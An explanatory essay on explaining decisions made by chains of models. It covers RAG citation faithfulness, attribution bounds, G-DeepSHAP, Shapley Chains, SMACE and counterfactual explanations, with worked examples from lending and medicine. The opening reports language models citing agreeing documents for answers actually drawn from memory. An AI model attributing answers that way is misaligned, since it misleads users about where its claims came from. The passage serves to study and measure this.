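A citation can look right and still misreport where an answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that has memorised that Berlin is the capital of Germany, answers from memory, and then cites a document that agrees. The paper calls this post-rationalisation and reports it in up to 57% of citations in its experiment. *RAG-X* (2026) describes a medical system that answered 71% of questions correctly, although its search had found the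 relevant text for only 57.6%. The system therefore answered at least 13% of questions correctly without the relevant text.

The doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026) gives a lower bound on how often attribution must fail in a pipeline of k such stages. If each stage post-rationalises with probability 0.10, it has a 0.90 chance of a correct attribution, so k independent stages are all correct with probability 0.90^k, and the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.90^k. The bound is therefore 0.19 for two stages, 0.34 for four and 0.65 for ten.

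The proof also has to show that no method can do better than 0.10 at a stage. Guo constructs a pipeline in which the language model makes the same claims with the same probabilities whether it uses the documents or its memory, and in which its internal activity doesn't reveal which it used. The best any method can do is credit the documents every time, which is wrong one time in ten. Guo only sketches the argument for the internal activity.

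The figures have three limitations. The bound is a worst case. For any attribution method there is some pipeline on which it fails this often, but the bound does not predict how often it will fail on a particular pipeline. Guo also notes this, and reports 87.2% precision on real benchmarks for a method that removes a document and checks whether the claim becomes less likely. The figures also hold only if the stages are independent. If the same questions cause mistakes at every stage, the chance of at least one mistake could stay at 0.10 however long the pipeline is. Finally, Guo defines error as the fraction of the attribution that is wrong, but the proof bounds the chance that any of it is wrong. With ten stages, the chance of at least one mistake is 0.65, but on average only one stage in ten is misattributed.

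*The Critical Horizon* (2026) finds a different limit for anyone who sees only the final outcome. If a fraction η of a step's influence survives each later step, they can identify the step's effect only up to about ln(nΔ²)/ln(1/η) steps back from the outcome, where n is the number of recorded runs and Δ² measures how distinct the possible causes are. In a simulation with 1,000 runs per hypothesis, Δ² = 9 and η = 0.7, the formula gives about 26 steps. Accuracy was 89% one step from the outcome and fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at about 23 steps. With η = 0.8, accuracy stayed above chance for all 40 steps. The loan system has only a few steps, so this limit matters more for longer chains.

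Recording what passes between the stages reduces how much must be inferred from the outcome. *From Logs to Faults* (2026) uses logged calls between components to locate faults in five open-source retrieval pipelines. Its method worked less well on pipelines it had not been tuned on, and it does not cover agents that choose their own steps.

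## Can credit for a decision be passed back through a chain of models?

If the firms record their scores, each can explain its own part of a decision. The bank can attribute the refusal to the fraud score and the credit score, and each supplier can attribute its score to the applicant's details. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) proposed a way to join such explanations into one. The method, Generalized DeepSHAP (G-DeepSHAP), starts from the final output and works backwards, dividing each score's share of the output among the inputs to that score. It handles chains of linear models, neural networks and decision trees, because a fast attribution method exists for each. The result approximates the Shapley values of the whole system, which the bank would get by wrapping all the models as one function.

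### From the decision back to the inputs

The method compares the applicant with one baseline customer at a time. It first attributes the last model's output to that model's inputs, including the scores. It then divides each score's attribution by the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline customer's to get a rate per point. It also uses attribution within the supplier's model to calculate how many points each of the applicant's details added to the score. Multiplying those points by the rate gives each detail's share of the final output. In a longer chain, the method repeats these steps until it reaches the original inputs. Finally, it averages the results over many baseline customers.

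For one baseline customer, the attribution of input j is

C(j) = Σ φⱼ(m) × C(m) / [m(x) − m(b)],

where the sum runs over every intermediate output m that j feeds into. Here m(x) and m(b) are the values of m for the applicant and the baseline customer, φⱼ(m) is the number of points that j adds to m, and C(m) is the attribution that m has already received from the later models. If m(x) and m(b) are equal, the method counts that term as 0.

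In the earlier arithmetic example, the applicant's four cards added 2 to both her scores, her year since a missed payment added 1 to her credit score, and the bank subtracted the fraud score from the credit score. The credit score gets 3 and the fraud score gets −2. Dividing these amounts by the changes in the scores, 3 and 2, gives rates of 1 and −1 per point. The cards therefore get 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 and the year gets 1 × 1 = 1, both of which are correct.

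Chen and colleagues prove that the method satisfies a condition called efficiency, which means that at every stage the attributions add up to the difference between the system's output for the applicant and its output for the baseline customer. This holds because each step back divides a score's attribution among the supplier's inputs, whose contributions sum to the whole change in that score. Efficiency does not guarantee that the total is divided correctly among the inputs.

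If every model in the chain is a weighted sum, the individual attributions are also correct, with one exception. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021), the preprint of the same work, omits this exception from its proof. Suppose missed payments take 20 points off an applicant's credit score and a long borrowing history adds 20, so she scores the same as the baseline customer. The two inputs should get equal and opposite attributions, but the rule for equal scores gives both 0.

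An older method, DeepSHAP, compared each input with a single baseline, an average case. Among other changes, Chen and colleagues averaged over many baselines instead. With one baseline, any feature that matches it gets no credit. When they compared photographs with an all-black image, black pixels got almost no credit, even where the object in the photograph was black. Using 1,000 random photographs as baselines largely removed this bias.

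### A device that never mattered

This invented example does not come from Chen and colleagues. The fraud firm raises a flag if an applicant's address and device are both new. The credit firm raises a flag if the address is new, whatever the device. The bank refuses anyone with at least one flag. An applicant with a new address always gets the credit firm's flag, and one with an old address gets neither flag, so refusal depends on the address alone. When an applicant with a new address and a new device is compared with a customer who has an old address and a known device, the true Shapley values are 1 for the new address and 0 for the new device.

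G-DeepSHAP starts with the bank's rule. Either flag is enough for a refusal, so the two flags share it equally.

| Step | Fraud flag | Credit flag |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution from the bank's rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change in the flag from the baseline | 1 | 1 |
| Rate (attribution ÷ change) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Address's attribution within the supplier's model | 0.5 | 1 |
| Device's attribution within the supplier's model | 0.5 | 0 |
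| Passed back to the address (rate × attribution) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Passed back to the device (rate × attribution) | 0.25 | 0 |

The address gets 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 and the device gets 0.25. The numbers add up to 1, as efficiency requires, but a notice with room for two reasons would list the new device as one of them. If the applicant then reapplied from her old phone, the bank would still refuse her.

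The error comes from the first step, which divides the refusal between the flags. The calculation includes a case where the fraud flag is up and the credit flag is down. The bank would refuse in that case, so the method assigns half of the refusal to the fraud flag. But that case can never occur, because anything that raises the fraud flag also raises the credit flag. The bank's explanation treats the flags as independent, and neither supplier can see that they aren't.

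Two of the usual conditions on Shapley values fail here. An input with no effect should get no credit, and two systems that always give the same output should get the same explanation, which is called implementation invariance. If the bank replaced all three components with the single rule "refuse if the address is new", every decision would stay the same, but the method would now give 1 and 0. Chen and colleagues chose the interventional version of the Shapley value partly because the conditional version can give credit to inputs that a model never uses. Passing attributions back through a chain can reintroduce that problem.

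Using more baselines reduces the error but doesn't remove it. Suppose 80 of 100 baseline customers have an old address and a known device, and the other 20 have an old address and a new device. The method makes no mistake with those 20, since their devices match the applicant's. The averages are 0.8 for the address and 0.2 for the device.

The method can also fail when no two models share an input. Suppose the bank refuses anyone with a credit score below 600, and a baseline customer scores exactly 600. Compared with him, an applicant loses 50 points for missed payments and gains 49 for her long borrowing history, so she scores 599. The method attributes the whole refusal, counted as 1, to the one-point drop in credit score, a rate of 1 ÷ (−1) = −1 per point. It then gives her missed payments 50 and her history −49, although the true Shapley values are 1 and 0. Even as one of 100 baselines,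 this customer would add 0.5 to the average for missed payments. The output of a model made of many trees changes in smaller steps than a single cutoff, so its errors would probably be smaller.

### Tests on a simulated lender

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a chain much like the one in the loan example. They used the HELOC data set, which contains homeowners' anonymised applications for credit secured on their homes and records whether each applicant repaid within two years. The simulated fraud model was a set of decision trees with three inputs about when the applicant had opened accounts. The credit model was a neural network with nine inputs, mostly about payment history. The bank's model, another set of trees, used the other two models' scores and the ten remaining inputs.

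The bank's model had an AUC of 0.681, which means it ranked an applicant who repaid above one who did not about 68% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. The researchers explained 1,000 of the model's outputs, using 100 applicants as baselines.

They checked the explanations with ablation tests, a form of the removal test that Shanklin and colleagues discuss. These tests replace a person's inputs with average values one at a time, starting with the inputs that have either the most positive or the most negative attributions. The faster the output falls in the first case or rises in the second, the better the explanation. In the lending chain, they replaced up to five of the 22 inputs. They compared G-DeepSHAP with LIME, KernelSHAP (the model-agnostic version of SHAP) and IME (an older method that also estimates Shapley values by sampling). They ran similar comparisons on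 two other chains.

| Chain | Speed of G-DeepSHAP | Ablation results |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and credit models feeding a bank's model | At least hundreds of times faster than KernelSHAP and IME, about 10 times faster than LIME | Close to KernelSHAP and IME, much better than LIME |
| Neural network feeding trees that recognise handwritten zeros | About 10 times faster than the next fastest, KernelSHAP | Better than KernelSHAP and LIME, close to IME |
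| Model of death risk feeding a measure of its own error | About 100 times faster than all three | Best when removing negative inputs, close to the best for positive ones |

The speed advantage depends partly on how many samples the other methods draw, which the researchers set to 100,000 for the handwritten zeros. Sampling methods have also improved since. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) presents provably efficient estimators related to KernelSHAP, so a new comparison might show a smaller gap.

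The ablation results are encouraging on average, but the test could miss errors like the one with the device because it uses only the order of the attributions, not their size. In the example with the two flags, G-DeepSHAP ranks the address above the device, which matches the order of the true values. Removing the address first reverses the refusal at once, so the explanation gets a perfect result even though it is wrong about the device.

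The simulation also left out what caused that error. The fraud and credit models shared no inputs, whereas real suppliers may well both use an applicant's address. According to *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the "fraud" model was trained to predict repayment, like the other two, so the experiment didn't include a supplier whose score measured something else.

When the researchers explained only the bank's model in the experiment, the fraud and credit scores came out as extremely important, which would tell an applicant very little. Passing the attributions back showed that the fraud score had relied heavily on how long ago the applicant opened her oldest account, and the credit score on the time since her last missed payment. Oddly, fewer months since a missed payment counted in the applicant's favour, probably because the data set uses a negative code for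 people with no missed payments, which the model would treat as a very low number of months. An applicant who was not told about this code would draw the wrong conclusion from the explanation.

### Exchanging attributions between firms

Chen and colleagues describe how separate firms could do the same calculation. The bank attributes its decision to its own inputs and the two scores, then sends each supplier the amount attributed to its score. Each supplier divides that amount among its own inputs and returns the results, and the bank gives the applicant the combined explanation. No firm has to hand over its model. At the time, Chen and colleagues knew of no other method that could explain a chain of models belonging to different institutions.

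Tracing the refusal back through the models could help the man who was no longer refused when his old address replaced his new one. If his move affected his fraud score, the explanation would trace the refusal through that score to the move. If the credit firm confused his records with someone else's, the explanation would trace the refusal through his credit score to unpaid debts, which he would know were not his.

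The exchange works only if every firm cooperates and all of them use consistent baselines. The second condition is hard to meet. The rate per point differs for each baseline customer, so the bank can't send one average figure. With 100 baselines, it would have to send each supplier 100 numbers about every applicant. All three firms would also need records for the same 100 people, or would have to agree on 100 invented people.

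The bank and its suppliers would also have to agree on what kind of people to compare an applicant with. Chen and colleagues explained a model's estimate of a 74-year-old man's risk of death by comparing him first with the general population and then with other older men. In the second explanation, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less and his physical activity mattered more. They recommend comparing people with others who share characteristics they can't change, such as age. Shanklin and colleagues favour a baseline close to the boundary between approval and refusal. Either could be reasonable for a lender.

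Each firm may use any attribution method that satisfies efficiency, which makes cooperation easier but the results harder to compare. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) applied two SHAP tools to the same fraud-detection network and found only moderate agreement between their rankings of the most important features, with a rank correlation of 0.49 (1 would mean the same order). An applicant's explanation could therefore change because a supplier switched tools.

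The bank also has little means of checking the attributions its suppliers return. It can use efficiency to check their total, but a supplier could move the attribution for an embarrassing input to a harmless one without changing that total.

Sharing attributions can also reveal how a model works, even if the models are kept separate. In the arithmetic example, the credit firm knows that its score rose by 3 and learns from the bank that the score's attribution was 3. If it knows or guesses that the bank uses a weighted sum, it can infer that its score has a weight of 1. It would learn less from each applicant if the bank's model were more complicated, but the firms would exchange numbers about every applicant. Applicants' information can leak too, since the bank would receive attributions for borrowing records it has never seen. *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values* (2024) treats the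 recovery of private inputs from such explanations as a serious risk.

### The warning about high-stakes decisions

Chen and colleagues think G-DeepSHAP may be better suited to debugging models and finding patterns that deserve closer study, because it doesn't guarantee conditions such as implementation invariance. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running an exact method to completion or using models that people can interpret directly. But they consider neither option feasible when different firms own the models, and call G-DeepSHAP "a promising direction" for such cases. Both the warning and the exception apply to their main example, a high-stakes loan refusal by several firms' models.

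One of their experiments shows the kind of debugging they have in mind. They trained the model of death risk on health surveys from 1999 to 2008, then changed people's weights in some later surveys from kilograms to pounds without giving the model any indication of the change. Attributions for the model's error exposed the problem among people who had died, but not clearly among survivors. A developer can make good use of a tool that finds a fault in only some cases, because one clear sign is enough to start looking, but an applicant has only her own case, and the fault may not show up there.

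Exact Shapley values may be more feasible than Chen and colleagues suggest, since a supplier can score altered records without handing over its model. In their simulated chain, the fraud firm would have to score 2³ = 8 mixtures of the applicant's details and a baseline customer's, and the credit firm 2⁹ = 512. The bank could then calculate the exact values by running its own model on all 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations. That might be acceptable for one disputed refusal and a few baselines. But a credit model with 30 inputs would need about a billion scores per baseline, so the firms would have to sample. The suppliers would also reveal far more about their models' behaviour than they would by exchanging attributions.

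### Shapley Chains

*Shapley Chains* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to classifier chains, which predict several things about the same case in sequence, using each prediction as an input to the next. In the paper's example, a chain predicts whether a patient has obesity, then uses that prediction to help predict psoriasis, a skin condition. An explanation of the psoriasis model alone might mention genes, environment and the obesity prediction but leave out diet and exercise, which affect the result only through obesity. A patient reading it could conclude that nothing she does would affect the result.

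Shapley Chains separates an input's direct contribution from its indirect one. It finds the indirect contribution by dividing the attribution of each earlier prediction among that prediction's inputs, in proportion to their attributions for it. If there is a single baseline and the attributions keep their signs, this is the same calculation as G-DeepSHAP's, because the attributions within a model sum to the change in its output. It would therefore also give 0.75 and 0.25 in the device example.

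For simplicity, Ayad and colleagues make all contributions positive, though they note that users can keep the signs. A lender would have to keep them, because otherwise the cards in the arithmetic example would get a credit of 2 through each score, or 4 in total, instead of 0.

In one test, a chain predicted three facts about two yes-or-no inputs: whether both were true ("and"), whether at least one was ("or"), and whether exactly one was ("xor"). When the "xor" model came last, it relied on the other two predictions, and Shapley Chains traced its output back to the two inputs. SHAP found no contribution when applied to a separate "xor" model. But that model had only the two inputs, and a linear classifier can't learn "xor" from those alone, so there was little for SHAP to find. Applying SHAP to the whole chain as one function would have been a fairer comparison.

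The order of the predictions also changed the explanation. In two of the six possible orders, the inputs contributed to "xor" only indirectly. In two others they contributed both directly and indirectly, and in the two where "xor" came first they contributed nothing. An engineer's choice of order therefore affects what a person is told, though this isn't an error in itself, because different chains are different models.

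Ayad and colleagues also used census data on more than 32,500 people, with a chain of models that predicted sex, occupation and income. Hours worked per week contributed more to the predicted occupation indirectly, through predicted sex, than directly. The researchers relied on their own judgment of whether the rankings made sense and did not test them with end users.

*Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for models that predict several things at once, an attribution rule can satisfy all the classical Shapley conditions only if it explains each output separately. Any method of this kind, which uses the attributions for one prediction to explain another, must therefore violate at least one condition. In the example with the device, it violates the condition that an input with no effect gets no credit.

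### Newer methods

Several methods from 2026 also pass attributions along a path, though mostly for systems with a simpler structure or a single owner. *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios* (2026) takes attributions for a model that decides how much to invest in each asset and carries them forward to measures of the portfolio's performance. It uses the chain rule from calculus, which requires every step after the model to change smoothly with its inputs, and the bank's cutoffs do not. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) follows direct and indirect causal paths between a model's features, such as from income to savings to default, while *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) intervenes on the links between features. The last two methods need a graph of how the features influence one another, which is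 usually much harder to obtain than a diagram of which model feeds which.

*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (2026) assigns Shapley values to the models instead of to their inputs. To explain why a suite's forecast was wrong, it replaces the actual values with the models' values one model at a time and records how the gap changes. It then averages each model's changes over every order of replacement. The models' shares add up to the whole gap, unlike the separate gains in the image-captioning experiment by Nushi and colleagues. A bank could use this to decide which supplier to question, but the applicant would still not know which of her details had mattered.

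An organisation that holds all the models can avoid the approximations involved in passing attributions back through the chain. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) explains a credit-risk system in which a neural network combines the outputs of five other models. The paper treats the whole system as one function and estimates Shapley values for 17 inputs in 100 cases, using 200 background samples.

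## How can a decision that mixes models and business rules be explained?

In the loan example, the bank makes the final decision using rules that compare two scores with limits set by its staff. *SMACE* (Lopardo, Garreau and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for building systems this way. A company can change a rule quickly when its policy changes, but would have to retrain a model. A strict requirement, such as a minimum age, is also hard to build into a model that learns from data.

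Such rules are easy to read, but their sharp limits cause trouble for methods that change the inputs and watch the output.

### What fixed limits do to LIME and SHAP

Lopardo and colleagues illustrate the problem using a rule without any models. Three inputs take random values between 0 and 1, and the system accepts a case if x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.6 and x₃ ≥ 0.2. The table gives explanations of one refusal, including one from SMACE, the method they propose.

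| Condition | Value | SHAP | LIME | SMACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.9 |
| x₂ ≥ 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.08 | −0.21 | −0.5 |
| x₃ ≥ 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.8 |

The case misses one limit by 0.1 and another by 0.5, but SHAP and LIME each score the two failures equally. According to Lopardo and colleagues, this happens because small changes to the case never alter the outcome. That can't be the whole reason, because by default both methods also try values far from the case.

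SHAP's tie between x₁ and x₂ follows from the definition of the Shapley value. With random inputs, the system accepts 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16% of cases. It accepts none when x₁ is 0.6 or x₂ is 0.1, whatever the other inputs are, so the two values have the same effect in every combination. Shapley values satisfy a symmetry condition, set out in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025), which requires equal scores for such inputs. The exact score is −0.087 for each. An x₂ of 0.59 would get the same score as 0.1, and drawing more samples would not separate them.

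LIME gives both inputs the same weight for a different reason, which Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) worked out mathematically in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. The standard version for tables splits each input's range into four bins, each holding a quarter of the data. For each input, it then records only whether an altered copy falls in the same bin as the original case, so any two cases in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random noise. If all copies count equally, an input's weight is 4/3 times the difference between the acceptance rate in its bin and the overall rate. No case is accepted with x₁ between 0.5 and 0.75 or with x₂ below 0.25, so both inputs get 4/3 × (0 − 0.16) = −0.21.

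LIME's bins can even give a score the wrong sign. In another case, x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 0.51, 0.6 and 0.2, and only x₁ fails. LIME still gives x₃, which meets its limit exactly, a score of −0.20 because most values in its bin (0 to 0.25) would fail. An applicant reading this explanation would think that a requirement she had met had counted against her.

Explaining the underlying score instead of the decision avoids the sharp limit, but it can highlight an input that made no difference to the decision. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) gives an example with three yes-or-no inputs, a score of 22 and a limit of 1. One input has the largest Shapley value, 10 of the 22 points. Yet removing it leaves a score of 2, still above the limit, and no combination of the other inputs would make it change the decision.

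### How SMACE works

SMACE stands for Semi-Model-Agnostic Contextual Explainer. It treats each model as a black box but makes direct use of the rules, which the company knows because it wrote them. The method rests on three assumptions:

- Rules refer only to numbers, though the models may also use categories.
- Each condition concerns one input or one score, which excludes a rule such as "income must exceed the loan".
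- Models use only the original inputs, never another model's output.

The bank in the loan example breaks the assumption about models because its own model uses the fraud and credit scores, though Lopardo and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for most real applications. If the bank could query both suppliers freely, it could treat the three models as one function and apply SMACE to it. Otherwise it would need a method for chains of models, such as G-DeepSHAP.

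SMACE starts with the rules. It scales every input and score to run from 0 to 1, using the smallest and largest values in the training data, and measures the distance d from the case's value to the limit. The rule contribution is

r = 1 − d if the case meets the condition, and r = d − 1 if it does not.

In the table, x₁ misses its limit by 0.1 and gets 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, while x₂ misses by 0.5 and gets −0.5. An input that appears in no rule gets 0.

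The values closest to a limit get the largest scores, because small changes in them matter most. This helps an analyst find borderline cases, but an applicant would probably take −0.9 to be a bigger obstacle than −0.5, when it means she is closer to the limit. The scaling can also hide differences. If one customer in the training data earns £10 million, an applicant who is £20,000 short of the minimum income gets about −0.998, and one who is £1,000 short gets almost the same.

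The next step explains the models. SMACE runs an attribution method on each one, by default the model-agnostic version of SHAP, and turns the results into shares:

φ̂ⱼ(m) = |φⱼ(m)| / Σᵢ |φᵢ(m)|,

where φⱼ(m) is the attribution of input j in model m. The shares put models with different units on one scale. The final score of input j combines both steps:

eⱼ = rⱼ + Σ rₘ φ̂ⱼ(m),

where the sum runs over the models and rₘ is the rule contribution of model m's output. An input thus gets its own rule contribution plus a share of each model's.

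### A worked example with two models

Lopardo and colleagues apply this to the same refused case, with values of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.4, in a system with two simple models:

m₁ = x₂ + 2x₃ and m₂ = 700x₁ − 500x₂ + 1000x₃.

The system accepts a case if x₁ ≤ 0.5, x₂ ≥ 0.6, m₁ ≥ 1 and m₂ ≤ 600. Here m₁ is 0.9 and m₂ is 770, and the case fails all four conditions. No rule uses x₃, so it affects the decision only through the models.

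The scores can be reconstructed approximately by assuming that each input averages 0.5 and that the training data cover the full range of possible outputs. This gives a rule contribution of −0.97 for m₁ and −0.92 for m₂.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own rule contribution | −0.90 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Share of m₁ | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Share of m₂ | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Added through m₁ | 0 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
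| Added through m₂ | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Total | −1.07 | −1.64 | −0.57 |
| Score reported in the paper | −1.03 | −1.73 | −0.54 |

The small differences in the last two rows are expected with random data. SHAP and LIME again tie x₁ with x₂, and both give x₃ a small positive score. Lopardo and colleagues consider SMACE's negative score for x₃ correct because x₃ contributes heavily to m₂, which is over its limit.

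### Does every negative input have to change?

On negative inputs, Lopardo and colleagues write that "to change the decision, each of them must be moved." Their own example contradicts this, although they do not report the following check. Lower x₁ to 0.5, raise x₂ to 0.6 and leave x₃ at 0.4. Then

m₁ = 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 and m₂ = 350 − 300 + 400 = 450.

The case now meets all four conditions, and x₃ has not moved.

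The error comes from the absolute values in the shares, which discard the direction of each effect. At 0.4, x₃ is below average, which lowers both m₁, which is already too low, and m₂, which is too high. So x₃ hurts the case through m₁ and helps it through m₂, but SMACE counts both effects as negative. If the shares kept their direction, x₃ would get about −0.07 instead of −0.57, and the other two scores would stay the same.

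Acting on the negative score could harm the applicant. SMACE doesn't indicate which way to move x₃, and once x₁ and x₂ are corrected, the system accepts only x₃ values between 0.2 and 0.55. An applicant who corrected both and also raised x₃ to 0.6 would raise m₂ to 650 and be refused again.

SMACE can also overlook an input that has to change. Suppose a lender requires a scaled income of at least 0.6 and an affordability score of at least 0.7, and the affordability score equals scaled income. An applicant with a scaled income of 0.6 just meets the income rule, which gives +1, but falls 0.1 short of the affordability limit, which gives −0.9. Her income's total is +0.1, although she could only be approved with a higher income.

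### What a counterfactual gives instead

A counterfactual explanation for the refused case with two models is that the system would have accepted it if x₁ had been 0.5 and x₂ had been 0.6. No smaller change would have worked, because the rules set limits directly on both inputs. From this, the person learns what to change, in which direction and by how much. The explanation leaves out x₃.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define counterfactual explanations for whole systems, however many models they contain. An explanation is a set of inputs for which replacing all of them with reference values changes the decision, but replacing only some does not. In one of their case studies, a charity's system multiplies a household's predicted chance of donating by its predicted donation, then writes to the households in the top 5%. For one household that was sent a letter, the average size of past gifts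 had a negative Shapley value in the model that predicts the donation, which suggests that it counted against sending the letter. Yet this input appeared in all six counterfactual explanations the researchers found.

They also show how moving a limit changes what an applicant needs to do. They trained a model on data from a US lending platform and simulated a lender that refuses anyone with an estimated chance of default above 23%. One refused applicant could have got the loan by bringing either the loan amount or their income to the average. If the limit had been 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have needed to do both. When only those two inputs can vary, SHAP gives each a value of 0.5 under both limits, as it did for the two fraud rules.

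The reference values matter here as much as they do for SHAP. Fernández-Loría and colleagues usually use the average, which would give no explanation for the refused case with two models, because an x₂ of 0.5 is still below 0.6. For the lending data, they also tried using the value expected for similar approved applicants. The loan amount, which had been a sufficient reason on its own for two of the refusals they examined in detail, then disappeared from the explanations, and low income became the main reason.

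Searching over possible input values avoids dependence on the average. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (Geada, Teofili and colleagues, 2021) presents such a search for business systems that mix rules with models. The program looks for a counterfactual, a changed set of inputs that produces the desired outcome. It leaves anything the user has marked as fixed unchanged, keeping other changes small and few where possible. On a credit card approval model, it found a counterfactual for 197 of 200 random refused cases, usually by changing one input.

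The nearest change can still be poor advice. For a 21-year-old applicant with a debt score of 3.5, the program recommended raising the score to 4.02. Lowering it to about 0.7 would also have worked, with a higher estimated chance of approval, but that was a larger change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) adds that applicants naturally assume that going beyond the suggested change is safe, which a complex model does not guarantee. Going further would not be safe with x₃ in the worked example.

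### Tests of SMACE on three data sets

Lopardo and colleagues also compared SMACE with SHAP and LIME on more realistic systems, using 100 cases from each that did not meet the rules. For each case, they replaced the inputs that a method had scored as negative with random values centred on the originals. They did this 1,000 times and counted how often the altered case met the rules. They took a higher share as a sign that the method had found the right inputs.

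| System | Models and rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer treatment | One model of the risk of malignancy, five limits on measurements | SMACE best throughout |
| Fraud detection | One fraud model, five limits on amounts and balances | SMACE and SHAP level |
| Retention offers by a phone company | Two models (risk of leaving and value of the customer), three limits on customer data | No clear difference among the three methods |

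SMACE clearly won only one of the three tests. Lopardo and colleagues say that in the fraud test the direct limits influenced the decision more than the model did, and they call the retention data a stress test because many of the inputs are categories. They add that the comparison ignores SMACE's ranking of the inputs, which they consider the method's main advantage.

The test also penalizes a method less for including an unnecessary input, as SMACE does with x₃, than for missing an input that breaks a direct limit. Some of the altered cases can usually still pass after the first error, but none can after the second. The 100 cases were random according to the main text, but according to the supplement they were the ones closest to the boundary. Using those cases makes sense for a test based on small changes, but the results give little indication of how SMACE would do for someone far from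 qualifying.

Lopardo and colleagues describe SMACE's rankings as tailored to the end user, but they did not test them with users. Geada and colleagues did not test their toolkit with users either, because they believed user studies may measure how plausible an explanation seems. Their experiments used single models, so they don't show how well the toolkit explains the mixed systems it was built for.

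### Later approaches

Some later methods use rules to produce the explanation as well as the decision. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (2025) describes a system that learns rules with exceptions from data and uses them to confirm a model's prediction, or to override it when the model is uncertain. On one biological data set, this raised a model's accuracy from 57.1% to 87.5%. But in another case the system rightly kept a confident model's prediction although the rules supported the opposite answer, so an explanation taken from those rules would not have been faithful to the decision.

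Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, presents CoGS, a method that gives a counterfactual and lists the changes needed to reach it one at a time, taking account of how one input affects another. This could help an applicant whose savings depend on her income, provided the rules describe that link correctly. *Explainability-Driven Quality Assessment for Rule-Based Systems* (2025) also finds the smallest change that would make a loan applicant eligible, but mainly to help the people who write the rules see whether the rules are too strict. *Extending LIME for Business Process Automation* (2021) adapts LIME to the order of steps in a business process.

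An explanation for a system like the bank's should probably begin with the conditions the applicant failed, giving her value and the limit for each, and then add a counterfactual for the whole system. Lopardo and colleagues object that a bare list of conditions can be long and doesn't show which ones are close. Giving each value beside its limit would show which are close, and ordering the rules would often shorten the list. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a design in which legal constraints override a model's score. If a legal constraint caused a refusal, the applicant should hear that first, since a better score wouldn't have helped.

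The same design lets staff adjust the limit on the risk score when the daily rate of false alarms rises. An applicant could therefore make the change she was advised to make and still be refused because staff had since changed the limit. The design also keeps old versions of its policies and can replay past cases, so a firm using it could at least check which limits applied on the day of a disputed refusal.

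## What should a person be told when the components disagree?

The bank's rules determine the decision when an applicant has a good credit score and a bad fraud score, so an explanation can follow those rules. Other systems report their models' outputs without resolving disagreements between them. For example, Hong and Fan's brain-disease system can give the same patient a probable diagnosis of Alzheimer's and a low risk of brain disease.

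### Two probabilities and a range

Hong and Fan propose reconciling such outputs with probabilistic argumentation. They treat each output as a statement with a probability, which may depend on whether another statement is true. They then look for a probability for every combination of true and false statements, such that the totals match all the models' figures at once, and usually many solutions fit.

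In their example, one model gives a 0.7 probability that the patient has a brain abnormality, and another gives a 0.6 probability that she has a cognitive abnormality. A diagnostic model gives a 0.6 probability of Alzheimer's if she has the brain abnormality and 0.5 if she has the cognitive abnormality. The example gives no probability of Alzheimer's for patients with both abnormalities or with neither.

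Of 100 such patients, 70 would have a brain abnormality, and 42 of those would have Alzheimer's. Sixty would have a cognitive abnormality, and 30 of those would have Alzheimer's. The total with the disease is at least 42, and could be exactly 42 because all 30 could be among the 42. Similarly, 28 of the 70 and 30 of the 60 don't have the disease. All 28 could be among the 30, so as few as 30 patients could be without the disease and as many as 70 could have it. The models' figures are therefore consistent with any probability from 0.42 to 0.70.

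Hong and Fan offer three criteria for choosing a solution, depending on the user's attitude to uncertainty.

| Criterion | What it chooses | Probability of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | The lowest probability | 0.42 |
| Laplace (maximum entropy) | The most even spread that fits the models' figures | 0.55 |
| Optimistic | The highest probability | 0.70 |

The names are unfortunate because few patients would consider a probability of 0.70 optimistic. Each criterion also adds assumptions that the models don't supply, and some of these have odd consequences. The probability can reach 0.70 only if all 30 patients without Alzheimer's have a cognitive abnormality. Everyone with normal cognition would then have the disease, compared with half of those with abnormal cognition. The maximum-entropy solution gives a patient with neither abnormality a 0.50 probability of Alzheimer's only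 because the example contains no information about such patients.

A patient who hears only "55%" can't know that the figure depends on such guesses, so giving her the range is more honest. Whether she needs the range depends on the decision that follows. If her doctor would order further tests at any probability above 0.3, the whole range leads to the same advice. If the doctor's threshold is 0.5, the patient should know that the models' results don't settle whether to order the tests. The hospital might also be able to narrow the range in this case, because the diagnostic model takes both findings as inputs and someone could run it on all four combinations instead of guessing.

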